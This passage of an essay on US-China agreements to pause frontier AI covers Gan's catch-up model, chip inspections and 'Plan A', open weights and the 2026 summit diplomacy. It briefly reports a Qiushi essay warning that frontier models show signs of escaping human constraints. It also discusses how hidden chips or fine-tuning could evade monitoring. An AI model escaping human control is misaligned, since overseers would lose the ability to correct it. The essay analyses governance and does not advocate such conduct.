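The argument over distillation therefore matters for arms control. If Lambert is right that Kimi K3 owed little to distillation, there may be less time to reach an agreement than the American companies' accusations suggest. But distillation is only one kind of diffusion, and a laboratory that copies the leader's published methods also depends on the leader.

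Gan estimates that halving diffusion would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and that cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5. On these figures, both distillation defences and chip controls give more time to respond to cheating. But if the restrictions led Chinese laboratories to learn to do without American help, and they later closed the gap again, China would be as close as before and harder to make an agreement with.

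The less computing power the follower has, the smaller the capability gap needed for an agreement to slow down. Gan calculates how far behind a follower that copies nothing must be for an agreement to start. It must be 11.6 months behind if it has as much computing power as the leader, 7.3 if it has half and 4.9 if it has a quarter. The same formula gives about 3.5 months for a follower with a seventh, which is roughly China's position. By that rough calculation, the present gap could be wide enough, mostly because of the American lead in chips. If the follower also copied the leader's work, it would catch up sooner.

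Which country publishes also matters. In Gan's model, diffusion runs from the leader to the follower, so Chinese releases don't directly speed China up. If American companies published their best models, the two countries would have equal models, but the United States would have far more chips. A secret American programme would then move faster than a secret Chinese one, so Beijing would have less time to respond than Washington.

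Gan probably exaggerates the danger from a follower that copies the leader's models by assuming that overtaking the leader's frozen models is decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day and overtakes the leader has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at about an eighth of the leader's speed. The leader restarts when the pause ends and still reaches the most advanced AI first. A temporary Chinese lead would therefore justify the alarm only if it were useful in itself, perhaps for hacking.

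### The case that equals bargain more readily

There is also a good argument that parity can help rivals agree to slow down. A state that expects to win a race has little reason to stop, whereas equals can both see that they might lose. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the rivals begin to show restraint only once they are level.

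Gan's own figures partly support this view. The main example assumes that each country would get half of the control in an open race. If the leader could expect 55%, the agreement would last only until month 10.8 instead of 18.9, and if it could expect 60%, only until month 2.9. The agreement fails sooner because the weaker state would get a smaller share under the agreement as well as in a race, so it has more to gain from a successful breakout. An agreement between otherwise similar countries is therefore easiest to sustain when their prospects in a race are equal.

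A lead gives the leader more time to respond, but it may also make the two countries' prospects less equal. Gan notes that these effects would oppose each other but does not combine them. If a six-month lead gave the leader a 60% share, the agreement would last less than three months, even though the follower would need a year to catch up.

Near parity probably makes governments more willing to talk, but it also makes their promises harder to police. Consistent with the first effect, the United States agreed to a dialogue on AI with China in 2026, about two months after K3 appeared. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reads the agreement as an admission that China is a serious competitor. But that summer's hacking incidents gave Washington another reason to talk. The second effect is still untested because neither side has yet promised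 any restraint in development.

### What inspectors could check

Most plans for a pause rely on locating and monitoring AI chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would restrict dangerous research, cap the computing power used in a training run, and track AI chips to check that nobody exceeded the cap. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

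The most detailed plan is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It presents its "Plan A" as a story set in the future, which the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume development in 2040. Each country declares its computing power and admits the other's inspectors. Gan's paper is partly a test of this plan. The plan's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's main example.

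According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the inspections would let the United States be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in sites it could audit. A remainder of 1.5% would be equivalent to about 42,000 H100s, based on ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese computing power. If inspectors accounted for the same share of American chips, the remainder would be equivalent to about 185,000 H100s, based on figures from Epoch AI and Stanford. Nvidia's spokesman said an advanced AI system requires a hundred thousand chips or more, so the hidden American chips might be enough to train one, while the hidden Chinese chips might not. Applying the same percentage to both countries could therefore leave Beijing much more exposed than Washington.

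Gan's model also leaves out the security risk of inspection. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a state. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a new model may also learn how to attack it.

### What published weights add and take away

Published weights make one part of verification easier. The two governments could set a limit relative to a model they have both tested, for instance by banning any model better than GLM-5.3 at building browser attacks. Neither would have to reveal a secret data centre or model to establish what GLM-5.3 can do.

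But a pause is a promise not to train a better model, and inspectors can't verify that promise by examining a published model such as GLM-5.3. Even a country that publishes some of its models still has to open its data centres so that inspectors can check what it is training.

States that agree to pause also can't recall models that are already public, and Özcan and colleagues found no international consensus in 2025 on how to govern them.

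Third countries could build on those models while the two leaders stood still. Gan's game has only two players, but its formula can give a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a country has a hundredth of the leader's research computing power, growing at the same rate, and copies nothing further once the pause begins. It would need about 24 months to catch up with the leaders if it started from an open model six months behind them, and about 37 months if it had to start 24 months behind. In that case, open weights would let a third country pass both leaders more than a year sooner.

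This overstates the value of downloading a model, because a country cannot learn how to train the next one from the weights alone. Still, a two-year pause would be risky if it did not account for third countries, because fine-tuning needs far fewer chips than training a model from scratch, and inspectors looking for large training runs could miss it.

The negotiators would also have to decide whether companies could publish models trained before the pause. If publication were allowed, open models might catch up with closed ones during the pause, and everyone outside the agreement would gain. A ban would make Chinese companies give up a large part of their strategy, while the leading American companies would mostly carry on as they do now.

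### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a new dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a new channel for reporting incidents. Both use the name "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

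Neither arrangement limits development. Berkowitz points out that the governments had not said which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other. The channel could still help them explain an attack like the one on Hugging Face more quickly. It would be little use for detecting a secret training run, because whoever was running it would not report it.

The leaders also described their aims differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

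On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest the official talks have come to the subject of open weights, because testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw. But exchanging practices does not commit a company to run a test or to withhold a model that fails one.

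In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would begin. Trump's two statements are compatible if he objects to international bodies but not to a private deal with Xi.

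In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent also reported a more specific agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This could reduce the risk of a war started by machine error. Compliance would be very hard to verify, since an officer could approve whatever a model recommends, whether the model is published or secret. Bessent added that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

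Washington tightened its chip restrictions in the same week. In Gan's model, tighter restrictions could help an agreement by slowing a Chinese breakout, but Beijing sees them as hostile. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and that the summit ended with a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

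### Pressure from outside the talks

Employees of leading AI companies had asked for more in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government about tools for pacing development. It appeared on 28 July 2026, some weeks before Amodei's essay. More than 1,200 employees had signed it by the next day, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August.

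Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

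The letter's signatories aren't asking anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford told Nolan that many of them do not want a pause, only the ability to have one later. That is a sensible request if Gan is right that cheaper monitoring does more than almost anything else to sustain an agreement. But the signatories come from American companies, and their request leaves out open weights. OpenAI backed this letter and also signed the one defending open-weight models.

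Beijing's concern became more visible in November, when an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. If Chinese leaders share that view, they have more to gain from cooperation and should be willing to accept more monitoring to get it. But an essay is weak evidence of what they would agree to in a negotiation.

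Other governments have tried to act without the two rivals. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Trump had rejected global rules four days earlier.

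### Whether anyone has covered open releases

None of these official initiatives, as governments and reporters have described them, sets a rule for publishing model weights. Özcan and colleagues recall that an earlier declaration, with 64 signatories at the Paris summit of February 2025, endorsed open-source AI for the public without distinguishing the most advanced models from the rest. The United States and Britain did not sign it.

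Plan A would require more openness. After the pause, all leading companies would have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, according to a summary by hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*. Each side could then see what the other was researching, which should make progress harder to hide. But shared algorithms would make the rivals more alike, and Gan finds that agreements between similar rivals need more monitoring and end sooner. The plan therefore depends on its inspectors finding nearly all the chips.

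China's draft export list is currently the most concrete proposal to govern open releases. Beijing could use it to hold back a dangerous model during a pause, but could also loosen the rules again without consulting Washington.
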